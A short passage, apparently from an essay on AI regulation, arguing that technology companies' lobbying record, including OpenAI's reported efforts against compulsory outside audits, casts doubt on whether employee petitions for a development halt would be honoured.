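Their record on lobbying gives some reason to expect this. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of publicly asking for regulation while paying lobbyists to fight it. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Audits would cost OpenAI far less than a halt. The employees who signed the petition may be sincere, but they don't direct their companies' lobbying, and many of them could change jobs during the first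 ten years of a halt.
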